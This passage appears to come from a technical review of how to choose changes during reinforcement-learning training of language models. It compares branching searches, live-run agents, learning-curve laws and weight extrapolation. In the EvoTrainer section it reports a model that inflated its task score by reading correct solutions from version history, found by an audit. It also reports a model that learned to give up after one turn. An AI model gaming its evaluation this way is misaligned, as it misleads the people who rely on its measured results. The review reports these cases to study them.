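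These branches are long compared with the training that remains. A 300,000-step branch covers about 29% of the training left at 1.0 million steps and 55% of that left at 1.5 million. Few teams would have enough compute to run branches this long on a large model. The whole procedure takes about 13 million steps, counting the diagnostic run, six pilot runs, a reference run and the 4.2 million branch steps.

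### What LLM-ALSO's results support

The main experiments cover five foraging tasks and two learning algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO. LLM-ALSO had the highest average return over training in nine of the ten combinations. On the 10-by-10 grid with QMIX, its average return was 0.32, compared with 0.25 for a version in which a single language model chose the shaping at the start and never changed it. Their highest returns were 0.95 and 0.83, respectively.

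On the largest grid with MAPPO, LLM-ALSO averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the single-model version and 0.42 without shaping. Those runs lasted 10 million steps and used 500,000-step branches at 1.5 and 2.5 million steps. Each branch covered only 6% or 7% of the remaining training, so a run can use fairly short branches and still end with good results.

The results do not show that the branch decisions caused the improvement. The run without shaping used far less computation in total, and LLM-ALSO searched for a good initial shaping before its first checkpoint. Wu and colleagues credit that initial search for the faster early learning on the largest grid. The reported learning curve also includes only the segments that were selected, which raises its average.

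In another test, Wu and colleagues kept the branches and the gate but replaced the Critic and Generator with one language model. The average return on the 10-by-10 grid fell from 0.32 to 0.26, so the quality of the candidates mattered even with the same gate. They acknowledge that "local branch outcomes cannot perfectly predict long-term training behavior".

*RHyVE* (2026) uses a similar method to choose between reward functions written by a language model. It copies the policy, the critic (a network that estimates future reward) and the optimiser state, then trains one short branch per reward function. It also varies the branch length to check whether the same reward function stays best. If the best one changes between 100 and 200 steps, a team has little reason to trust either result. A stable ranking is better evidence, although it can still change after the longest branch length tested.

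### LLMZero: a tree of training runs

Fang and colleagues use LLMZero to train language models with GRPO. It searches a tree in which each node is a training run with its own settings, and it keeps losing branches available. Each child run starts from a checkpoint of its parent with new settings, and the path from the root to the best node becomes the final training schedule. The runs go one after another because training a population of eight in parallel would have needed 256 GPUs.

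At each turn, the program chooses between continuing from an existing child and trying another change from the parent's checkpoint. The rule, a version of a standard tree-search formula called UCT, adds a score to a bonus for rarely visited nodes:

value = Q + 1.414 × √(ln N / n).

N is the number of visits to the parent and n is the number of visits to the child. Q starts from the validation score, rescaled so that the worst node so far gets 0 and the best gets 1. The program then applies a curve that favours nodes near the top, turning 0.5 into 0.16 and 0.9 into 0.71, and subtracts penalties for runs that failed or stopped early. For a new child, it uses the parent's own score and sets n to N/(k + 1), where k is the number of existing children.

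Suppose the parent has six visits and its only child has four. If the child has a rescaled score of 0.9 and the parent 0.5, continuing from the child has a value of 1.7 and creating a new child 1.3, so the search continues from the child. If the scores are swapped, the values are 1.1 and 1.8, and the program returns to the parent's checkpoint to try a different change. A low score delays the return to a node but doesn't prevent it, because the bonus grows as other nodes are visited. Each checkpoint can have at most two children with altered settings.

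A language model proposes each change after reading the parent's metrics and plots. Another checks every 15 minutes and stops the run if it has no realistic chance of beating the best validation score so far. These checks ended 62.1% of the nodes early and saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the computation. Checkpoints from stopped runs are kept, so the search can still build on them.

When the number of runs from scratch falls below a fifth of the number of continued runs, the program forces the next run to start from the original model, and the proposer sees no checkpoint information for that run. Fresh starts protect the search from a bad first run, whose weights every descendant would otherwise inherit. On the four main tasks, the best path always came from the original root. In a separate test with a deliberately poor KL setting, the best descendant of a fresh start scored 56.1%, compared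 with 51.5% for the best descendant of the original root.

### Paths through a worse stage

Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on music theory, chemistry, biomedical questions and WildSci, a set of science questions from several fields. Each task had 500 validation and 500 test questions. For three of the tasks, the table shows the highest validation score at each stage of the best path and the test score at the same point.

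| Stage | Music, validation | Music, test | Chemistry, validation | Chemistry, test | WildSci, validation | WildSci, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 65.8% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 60.8% | 54.8% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 65.8% | 31.0% | 33.6% | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 82.2% | 33.2% | 37.4% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 82.2% | 32.8% | 38.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| 5 | – | – | 35.6% | 40.5% | – | – |

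On music theory, the second stage started from step 20 of the first run, with a lower learning rate, double the KL penalty and tighter limits on the gradients. It peaked at 67.2%. The first run had continued with its old settings and reached 70.0% at step 30, which made it an unplanned no-change control. Greedy promotion would have rejected the second stage, but LLMZero continued from it, restored the old learning rate and KL penalty, and reached 83.0%.

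These results do not show that the model had to get worse before it could improve. The drop of 2.8 points is only 14 questions out of 500, and the test score did not drop. The third stage also contributed 100 training steps, compared with 20 for each of the first two, so longer training may explain much of the gain. Fang and colleagues do not report the branch needed to show that the drop helped, which would start directly from the first run and use the third stage's settings and length.

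The dip in chemistry is even weaker evidence. A fall from 33.2% to 32.8% is about two questions, and the test score rose. According to the paper's step counts, the final path also kept only three steps of that stage, 117 to 119. The 32.8% score came at step 132, after the next stage had branched off, so the final model never passed through the state that received it.

Both paths show that a branch can lose a short comparison and still lead to the best result in the search, which is a reason to keep the checkpoints of losing branches. Greedy promotion would have spent the remaining runs on other branches, so its result with the same budget is unknown.

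### When validation and test scores disagree

On WildSci, doubling the learning rate in the second stage made the KL divergence jump. In response, the third stage used a stronger KL penalty and a lower temperature, and policy entropy collapsed to about 0.2, compared with a healthy level of 0.7 to 0.8. The validation score rose by 0.2 points while the test score fell by 3 points. The fourth stage loosened the KL penalty and raised the temperature, which recovered most of the drop, but the final test score was still below that of the second stage.

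A team watching only the validation score would have seen steady progress. Sampling error could explain part of the 3-point drop, but entropy fell at the same time, which makes a real decline more plausible.

Fang and colleagues' figures give a Spearman correlation of only 0.25 between validation and test scores across all 16 nodes of the WildSci tree, compared with 0.94 across the ten nodes of the music tree. The correlation is probably lower in WildSci because the candidates' validation scores were closer together, ranging from 61% to 64%, compared with 56% to 87% in music. Both correlations compare scores on two sets of questions at the same checkpoint, so the validation score would probably predict a later result less well.

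### Multiple stages, transfer and a greedier agent

To test how much the multi-stage search contributed, Fang and colleagues limited each path to a single stage. The music test score fell from 82.2% to 72.8%. Combining stages therefore helped, but the gain could come from good branching decisions, from the extra training that a chain of stages allows, or from both.

Another experiment applied the four-stage music schedule unchanged to the other tasks. On chemistry, the copied schedule scored 41.3%, slightly above the 40.5% from the task's own search. On WildSci, the two were practically equal, at 58.3% and 58.5%. On the biomedical questions, the copied schedule scored 36.2%, well below the 42.6% from the search and also below the 39.0% from a fixed recipe. Choosing stages by their short-run scores was therefore clearly better than copying a schedule on only one of the three tasks.

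The search also depends on good proposals. In smaller tests on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 61.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 39.5%, lower than the 44.0% from ordinary GRPO without search.

The closest comparison with greedy promotion uses a general coding agent that plans its own experiments and tends to resume from the single best checkpoint. LLMZero scored higher than this agent on all four tasks.

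| Task | Agent | LLMZero, full search | LLMZero, first 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% |
| Biomedical questions | 40.2% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Music theory | 80.0% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| WildSci | 56.6% | 58.5% | 58.6% |

The agent and LLMZero had very different budgets. The agent managed only six to nine runs per task, because its long conversations made its language-model fees 73 times as high. Limiting LLMZero to eight runs makes the number of attempts similar, but not the amount of computation. On music theory, LLMZero's first eight runs used about 3,600 GPU-hours, six times as much as the agent's entire search. The agent also used a different language model and did not look at plots. We therefore can't attribute the agent's lower scores to its preference for the best checkpoint.

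On WildSci, the agent trained a better model than the one it selected. Its last run scored 60.3% on the test, above anything in LLMZero's tree, but only 61.1% on validation. The selection rule chose an earlier run with 62.1% on validation and 56.6% on the test. Picking out the highest test score afterwards exaggerates the loss, but the case shows how selecting on a noisy validation score can miss a good model.

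### AutoRL: checking a change before it enters the run

Tang and colleagues' AutoRL intervenes in a single live run instead of training competing branches. Four language-model agents monitor the training, the generated answers, the evaluations and the hardware. When they find a problem or a plateau, three other agents propose changes and criticise each other's ideas for up to five rounds. An eighth agent, the Orchestrator, makes the final decision.

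Before committing to a change, the agents can inspect the code, run small tests on ordinary processors and replay stored answers. For example, they can check a new grading rule on answers that the old rule graded wrongly and on answers that it graded correctly. In one case, a change meant to remove a penalty for overlong answers would sometimes have removed the penalty for repetition too, so that a repetitive answer scored 1.0 instead of 0.3. One agent traced the fault in the code, and another fixed it before the change took effect. Such an error could easily have gone unnoticed in a noisy training branch.

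Offline tests can show that a change works as intended, but not that it will improve the model. To assess improvement, AutoRL applies the change and compares later results with earlier ones. The run does not have a control without the change for each intervention, so this comparison cannot separate the change's effect from ordinary progress. If performance gets worse and stays worse, the Orchestrator can withdraw the change, often without returning to an earlier checkpoint. Keeping the current weights saves training time but does not undo any harm the change has already done to them.

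The most detailed record comes from a run that trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. The agents made 131 initial proposals, 110 of which concerned grading or data, then discussed them and merged and narrowed them to 51 recommendations. The Orchestrator approved 28, deferred 21 and rejected two. Twenty changes went into the run, and AutoRL later withdrew four of them.

Tang and colleagues also trained a model with the original recipe, without interventions. AutoRL's run peaked at 41.6% on a set of competition problems, compared with 31.3% for the unchanged recipe. At step 190, the last step they compare, the scores were 37.9% and 30.3%. AutoRL also did better on all nine final benchmarks. The unchanged run provides a control for the whole set of interventions, and LLM-ALSO's branch scores can't provide such a control. But we can't tell from this comparison which of the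 20 changes helped, and with only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

Another experiment started from a deliberately flawed recipe, with a crude grader and no KL penalty. The runs with AutoRL and with the unchanged recipe performed similarly at first, but by step 64 accuracy had risen from 65.5% to 73.2% with AutoRL and fallen to 56.1% without it. A short comparison near the start would have shown little benefit from changing the recipe. Four of the six main changes repaired the grader, which fits the earlier expectation that fixing a faulty checker gives a lasting benefit. The other two added and then strengthened a KL penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of change.

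Tang and colleagues also compared AutoRL with a general coding agent that supervised the same Qwen3 training. The agent applied six changes, withdrew three and went back to earlier checkpoints four times. Of its 273 training steps, 122 repeated step numbers it had already reached, and its accuracy peaked at 32.1%. When AutoRL used a different language model, GLM-5.2, its accuracy peaked at only 32.9%. AutoRL's advantage therefore depended heavily on the supervising model, luck, or both.

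*EAU* (2026) similarly changes rewards, simulated-user rules and training settings during a run. It can also resume from an intermediate checkpoint or restart after a failure it can't reverse. The paper argues that trying changes during a run is more efficient than waiting for the run to finish. But each change alters the starting point for the next, so the changes become harder to judge separately as the run goes on.

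### Branches that deserve rejection

A high score can also come from a fault in the test. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a version of a model for each proposed change to the training recipe, then keeps, drops or combines the changes. A language model makes the recommendations, and a person approves them. In one experiment, a model learning to fix software appeared to solve 48.8% of its tasks, so selecting by score alone would have promoted it. An audit found that it was reading the correct solutions in the project's version history. With that history removed, it solved 31.0%.

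In another version, the share of solved tasks rose from 29.7% at step 75 to 33.3% at step 125. Meanwhile, the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76, and many attempts became repetitive. The system rejected this version despite its rising score. The longer, repetitive attempts were a reasonable warning sign, but nobody continued the run to find out whether it would have collapsed.

Chen and colleagues did follow two other failures far enough to confirm them. Both versions multiplied the reward by a factor that fell from 1.0 to 0.7 as the model used more turns. One version solved 24.7% of tasks at the start, 17.7% at step 100 and none at step 175, because the model had learned to give up after a single turn. Meanwhile, the part of its reward meant to measure correctness rose from 0.83 to 0.91. A version without the turn penalty remained usable for hundreds of steps. The evidence for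 a total collapse is convincing even with only one training seed per version, but it would be much weaker for a difference of a few points.

### Wrong rejections that nobody sees

A team often notices when it has promoted the wrong branch, because the mainline stalls or gets worse, and it can then go back. It can't notice a wrong rejection this way, because the rejected branch ends after its short horizon. The team can therefore report a successful final model and sensible-looking rejections even if one of the rejected branches would have done much better.

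During the first 100 steps of AutoRL's Qwen3 run, the Orchestrator deferred a proposal to adjust entropy, pending more evidence. AutoRL introduced an entropy bonus at step 108 and raised it three times by step 153, and accuracy later climbed well above its plateau. Acting earlier might have saved many steps, or it might have disturbed training that was still going well. Finding out which would require a branch with the earlier change.

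LLMZero comes closest to testing whether early stopping discards runs that would have turned out best. If it often did, switching it off should have improved the final result. On music theory, the score was 82.8% without early stopping and 82.2% with it, a difference of three questions, and the search without it used more than three times as much computation. This is mild evidence that the stopping rule did little harm, but it comes from one comparison on one task. The two searches also produced different trees, so the result doesn't show how any particular stopped run would have ended.

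LLM-ALSO already trains a run that could be used to test its first promotion. This reference run starts from the same initial state as the mainline and keeps the original shaping until the end, so it is almost a full-length no-change control. Wu and colleagues' main results compare LLM-ALSO with other training methods rather than with this run. Reporting the reference run's final score for every seed would show whether the promotions together beat keeping the original shaping.

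Checking the rejected branches would take more compute, but a team could run a random sample of them to the end. In LLM-ALSO's shorter schedule, a branch from the first checkpoint needs another 750,000 steps to finish, and one from the second needs 250,000. Finishing one randomly chosen reject from each checkpoint would add 1 million steps to a procedure that already takes about 13 million, while finishing all 12 would add 6 million. If 30 such rejects from separate runs all ended below their mainlines, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than one rejection in ten was wrong. The choice needs to be random because a sample of near misses would give a very different error rate from a sample of obvious failures.

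## Extrapolating learning curves and weights

The scores from a rejected branch may indicate the result it would have reached if training had continued. A team could therefore fit a curve to each branch's scores and compare the projected endpoints instead of the latest scores. Several studies of RLVR have tested such projections on whole runs, using either validation scores or model weights.

### The sigmoid law

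Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a run's pass rate, the share of its answers that are right, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

- C is the compute spent so far, usually in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate before training.
- A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches.
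- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

If f is the fraction of the total gain made so far, the law is equivalent to f/(1 − f) = (C/C_mid)^B. Each doubling of compute therefore multiplies the odds f/(1 − f) by 2^B. With B = 1, a run has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 67% at twice that compute and 80% at four times. With B = 2, the figures are 50%, 80% and 94%.

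A short-run score depends on both how fast the model improves, which C_mid and B describe, and how good it can eventually get, which A describes.

### Two recipes that cross

Suppose a model starts at R₀ = 0.30, and B = 1 for both recipes. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.60 and C_mid = 1. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.70 but learns more slowly, with C_mid = 3.

| Compute | Recipe X | Recipe Y | X's lead |
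|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.61 | −3.5 points |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.69 | −9.1 points |

X's lead is largest at C = 1, but choosing recipe X because of that lead would be wrong for any run longer than C = 5.

The table compares runs that use one recipe from the start. Suppose instead that the team trains with X until C = 1, then switches one branch to Y and keeps X in the control. If the switched branch improves just as a pure Y run would from the same score of 0.45, it trails the control until C = 3.2, by at most 0.7 points, and leads by 4 points by C = 10. With 2 points of noise per score, a short comparison would pick the wrong branch slightly more than half the time. The rate of improvement, which FIRE PBT uses as a proxy, would also favour X. At the moment of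 the switch, the pass rate rises by 7.5 points per unit of compute under X and 5.2 under Y.

### Why early scores barely constrain the ceiling

When C is much smaller than C_mid, the law reduces to

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B.

Early scores can therefore be used to estimate the ratio of (A − R₀) to C_mid^B, but not the two quantities separately. Early in training, a run with a high ceiling and a late midpoint looks almost the same as a run with a low ceiling and an early midpoint.

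For example, a curve with a ceiling of 1.00 and C_mid = 6 passes through 0.40 at C = 1, just like recipe Y. Before that point, the two curves differ by at most about 0.3 points. A team would struggle to tell them apart, because even a test with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems can have a sampling error of 0.4 points. The difference only becomes easy to see once recipe Y's curve starts to bend. The gap is 3.3 points at C = 3, recipe Y's midpoint. At C = 10, the first curve predicts 0.74 and recipe Y's predicts 0.61, and their ceilings are 30 points apart.

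### How far the forecasts reached

Khatri and colleagues tested the law mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of the problems and scored the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem. To fit a curve, they tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, out of the fit because scores rose rapidly during that period before following the curve.

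Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the run up to 45,000. Most of the other long tests used a curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked its forecast up to 16,000.

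The estimated ceiling depended on the formula. A power law, A − D/C^B, which is the usual form for pretraining, gave the largest run a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards and 0.74 when fitted from 5,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases.

These successes are weaker evidence for short branches than the extrapolation distances suggest. The published values for the largest run, C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered only about 5% of the gain. In the standard 16,000-hour runs, the forecast covered the rise from 90% to 97%. After 5,000 GPU-hours, 5% of the largest run, the model had made only about a fifth of its gain, and the ceiling would have been much harder to estimate.

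The fitted ceiling, A, also varied by up to 0.015 either way across three runs of the same recipe, and Khatri and colleagues adopted a margin of error of 0.02. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the error, but it is clearly too large for fitted ceilings to separate two interventions that differ by 0.01.

The curve also cannot represent a collapse, because it only rises. A run with a standard GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Instability often came with more answers being cut off at the length limit. At the usual batch size of 768 answers, training typically broke down when 10% to 15% of them were cut off. In the more stable 8-billion-parameter runs, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. Logging this share would be an easy way to check whether a forecast is still trustworthy.

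### Changes that raise the ceiling and changes that add speed

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes one at a time on a baseline recipe. These runs took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or up to about 7,000 when a change proved stable. They combined the best changes into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted single choices to their old settings and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Change | Effect when added to the baseline | Effect of removing it from ScaleRL |
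|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference for the 8-billion model, worse results for Scout |
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO loss, two rules for weighting updates | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower |
| Ignoring prompts whose answers all get the same reward | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| PipelineRL, which sends each update to the answer-writing GPUs at once | Much faster, slightly higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower |

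In the second set of tests, every variant of the 8-billion model ended within the 0.02 margin of the others. The same change can thus appear to raise the ceiling in one recipe and affect only speed in another. The changes may fix overlapping problems, so that removing one does little harm while the others remain. Or the first ceilings may have been less accurate, because those fits came from much shorter runs and the baseline became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours. Either way, a team that relied on the old recipe's result for precision could expect a nine-point gain and get almost none.

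Recipe Y's slow start is realistic, because the changes that raised ScaleRL's own ceiling all slowed its early progress. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but also raised C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, the run with short answers had made 90% of its gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the run with long answers had made 34%. If both started with a pass rate between 0.20 and 0.40, the curves would cross between 28,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours.

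Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers had nearly the same effect, with a ceiling of 0.645 and a C_mid of 10,909. Policy entropy would not have helped a team choose, because it fell along almost the same path in both runs. With small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early, even while the pass rate on the held-out validation problems kept rising.

### A straight line in log compute

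Many runs end before their curves bend. For these, some researchers use a log-linear law:

R(C) = R₀ + b·ln(C/C_ref).

Each doubling of compute adds b·ln 2 points, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. The sigmoid is also nearly straight around its midpoint when plotted against log compute, so the two laws can look identical for much of a run.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the laws on two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One run trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. The researchers fitted both laws to benchmark scores up to step 200, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute.

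Forecasts over that range were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning. Single benchmarks were less predictable than their average. This was a harder test than Khatri and colleagues used, because their validation problems came from the same collection as their training problems.

Neither law was better in both runs. Scores in the mathematics-only run kept rising roughly as the log-linear law predicted. Scores in the mixed run levelled off, so the sigmoid fitted better and the log-linear forecasts became increasingly too high. This was hard to foresee from the first 200 steps. On AIME 2024 in the mixed run, the sigmoid explained 98.7% of the variation in the scores up to step 200, and the log-linear law explained 98.1%. Starting from the base model's score of 14.3%, the sigmoid forecasts 44.0% after 4,000 GPU-hours and the log-linear law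 forecasts 44.9%. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the forecasts are 45.7% and 51.5%, a difference of about six points due only to the choice of formula.

Fitted ceilings can be unreliable when a curve has not yet bent, as several fits show. On the MATH500 benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 100% for the mathematics-only run, the highest value the fit allowed, and 90.4% for the mixed run. Ranking the two datasets by ceiling would put mathematics alone almost ten points ahead, although the mixed run scored higher at step 200, 88.3% to 87.4%. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the mathematics-only run scored 35.3% at step 200, but its fitted ceiling was also 100%, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours.

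Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why such simple laws work. In their model, the policy first picks a strategy for a problem, then carries it out, and training makes strategies that earn reward more likely. With a single training problem and several simplifying assumptions, both laws approximate the benchmark score over a limited stretch of training. The fitted A in this derivation need not equal the score that training eventually approaches, so the theory supports modest forecasts more than treating A as a real limit.

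### Weights that move in nearly straight lines

Another way to forecast a run is to extrapolate its weights. If each weight keeps moving in the same direction at the same speed, we can calculate the later model's weights without further training.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's values across a run's checkpoints. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect line. Across 12 RLVR configurations, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. The log-probabilities that the models gave to the tokens in a fixed set of answers at each checkpoint were about as linear, with medians from 0.73 to 0.84.

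A weight following a random walk would have an R² of about 0.4 on average, so these values show a trend. The paper contrasts them with a median of 0.43 for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. But that run used a different model and a learning rate 1,000 times as high as in most of the RLVR runs, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference.

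Wang and colleagues think that noise in the reward causes the linearity. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so each update is very noisy. Over many steps, the noise mostly cancels and only the directions that successful answers share add up. In support of this, they found that randomly flipping the sign of the training signal for some tokens in supervised fine-tuning raised its median R² to 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again.

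To project a run, they take the weights W at steps t₀ and t₁ and calculate

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β[W(t₁) − W(t₀)], where β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀).

In projections from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose with the projected distance until around step 900 (β = 3) and then fell. Any error in the estimated direction grows in proportion to β. The best β differs between tasks, so a team has to find it on validation problems.

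Alternating between real training and projection keeps the errors smaller. With cycles of 20 real steps and 100 projected ones, the model exceeded 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. This 6.1-fold speed-up is the paper's main one. The speed-up was much smaller near the top of the curve, where a schedule with 100 steps of each kind needed 900 real steps to reach 40%, only 1.6 times faster than ordinary training.

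The researchers found that the weights stopped moving linearly near entropy collapse. Their theory also assumes a fixed set of prompts. If the training data change partway through, they expect the weights' path to bend and then straighten again, but they have not tested this.

Weights can follow a straight path during training without producing a good model. Raising the learning rate tenfold left the median R² at about 0.84, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 42% to 32%. Linearity can therefore help predict later weights, but it doesn't show whether the training settings are good.

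### One direction per matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found an even simpler structure. A model stores most of its weights in large matrices. Subtracting each original matrix from the trained one gives an update ΔW, which a standard method called singular value decomposition splits into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

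The pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. Each has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, describing one piece takes about 8,000 numbers, compared with 17 million for the full update.

Cai and colleagues kept only the largest piece of each update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. In a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the piece made up only 19% of the update's size before scaling. For supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure recovered only 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500.

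The largest piece also changed in a nearly linear way during training, with an average R² of 0.91. A method called AlphaRL uses this to predict the end of a run:

1. It extracts the largest piece of each update from several early checkpoints and records each checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500.
2. It fits a straight line that relates the piece to the accuracy.
3. It follows the line to the target accuracy and adds the resulting piece to the original model.

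The next table shows average scores over six benchmarks for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The averages are recalculated from the individual benchmark scores because some published averages contain small errors. The last column shows how much of the remaining gain AlphaRL captured.

| Algorithm | Training done | Score | With AlphaRL | Full training | Share of remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
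| DAPO | 10% | 40.5% | 46.5% | 53.4% | 46% |
| DAPO | 40% | 46.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 99% |
| GRPO | 10% | 39.4% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 30% |
| GRPO | 40% | 45.3% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 59% |
| RLOO | 10% | 39.1% | 43.7% | 51.2% | 39% |
| RLOO | 40% | 46.4% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 44% |

Cai and colleagues report that AlphaRL makes training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the final performance. That percentage includes the performance the checkpoint already had. With RLOO, another algorithm without a critic, the projected model reached 95% of the final score, but the checkpoint at 40% of training had already reached 91%.

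Early projections were weaker outside mathematics too. In a self-play run on the card game Kuhn poker, the win rate against a fixed opponent ended at 65%. Projecting from 10% of the way through training raised the win rate from 5% to 12%, and projecting from 40% of the way through raised it from 43% to 59%.

AlphaRL's target is a relative accuracy of 1, and the paper defines relative accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. If the method uses that definition, it needs the final score of the run it is supposed to predict. A team with an unfinished run would have to guess that score.

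### Forecasting a run and ranking changes

These studies all project runs whose settings stay essentially fixed, but a training change can alter the learning curve's ceiling, the speed of learning or the direction in which the weights move. None of the studies branched a run and tested whether projections ranked the branches correctly, so none measures how often projections pick the better of two branches.

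The AlphaRL table allows a small test of whether projections rank three algorithms better than ordinary scores do. At the end of training, DAPO was ahead of GRPO, which was slightly ahead of RLOO. The ordinary scores had the same order at 10% of training, but RLOO was first at 40%. The projections put RLOO ahead of GRPO at 10% but ranked all three correctly at 40%. With only one run of each algorithm and several gaps below one point, this is no evidence that projection improves the ranking. The later projections may also have benefited from the use of each run's final score.

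Khatri and colleagues provide better evidence that curves can help rank recipes. They fitted a separate curve to each of several published recipes and found that some recipes that led early had lower ceilings. When they trained the stable recipes for longer, the new scores stayed close to the curves. But they ran every recipe from the beginning, for thousands of GPU-hours, far more than a short branch uses.

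A 100-step branch would produce just one new score on Khatri and colleagues' evaluation schedule, which is too few to fit the curve's three unknown values. Scoring the branch more often would add points, but all of them would come from a small part of the curve. The intervention may also cause a temporary jump or dip, like the early phase that they leave out of their fits. Adding scores from before the branching point does not solve the problem, because they were measured under the old settings.

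The same applies to weights. Suppose a weight rises by 1 unit every 100 steps until step 500, then falls by 0.5 units every 100 steps after an intervention. It is 5 when the branch starts and 4.5 at step 600. A line from step 0 to step 600 predicts 15 at step 2,000, while a line through the branch alone predicts −2.5. Only the second line reflects the change, but it extends 100 steps of data to 1,500 steps after the start of the branch, so β = 15. In the example from Wang and colleagues, accuracy was already falling beyond β = 3.

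Fitting a curve to the scores from before a change can still give a rough estimate of how the run would have scored without it. This needs no extra training and would help a system such as AutoRL, which has no control run for each change. If the estimate is off by about 2 points, as the repeated runs of Khatri and colleagues suggest, it could confirm a large effect, such as AutoRL's overall lead of 7.6 points at step 190, but not the one- or two-point gains that most changes offer. It would be even less accurate in a run that had not yet started to level off.

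## Early measurements against final results

A team that cannot predict each branch's final score can still use early scores to decide which branches to train further. Staged tuning methods train many candidates briefly, drop the weakest and train the rest for longer. They depend on early rankings resembling final ones. Studies of training on fixed data have measured this resemblance directly. In reinforcement learning, most of the published figures concern the related problem of choosing which model to start training from.

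### Successive halving and Hyperband

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes successive halving as a method that tests a group of settings on a small budget, keeps the better half and doubles its budget. Suppose a team starts eight branches from a checkpoint and wants the last remaining branch to train for 800 steps.

| Round | Branches | Each trains until step | New steps in this round |
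|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 800 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 1 | 800 | 400 |

The total is 2,000 steps, compared with 6,400 for training all eight branches to step 800. This assumes each survivor resumes from its last checkpoint.

Greedy promotion at step 100 finds the best branch only if that branch already ranks first. Successive halving finds it if it ranks in the top four at step 100, the top two at step 200 and first at step 400. In the simple model from the second section, with a correlation of 0.3 between step-100 scores and final outcomes, the best of eight branches would rank first at step 100 about one time in four and in the top four about two times in three. With a correlation of 0.8, it would rank in the top four more than nine times in ten. Successive halving can still lose the best branch if it starts slowly, because dropped branches are never resumed.

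It is hard to know in advance how long the first round should last. Hyperband therefore runs successive halving several times with different starting budgets:

| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 for 100 steps | 4 for 200 | 2 for 400 | 1 for 800 |
| B | 6 for 200 steps | 3 for 400 | 1 for 800 | – |
| C | 4 for 400 steps | 2 for 800 | – | – |
| D | 4 for 800 steps | – | – | – |

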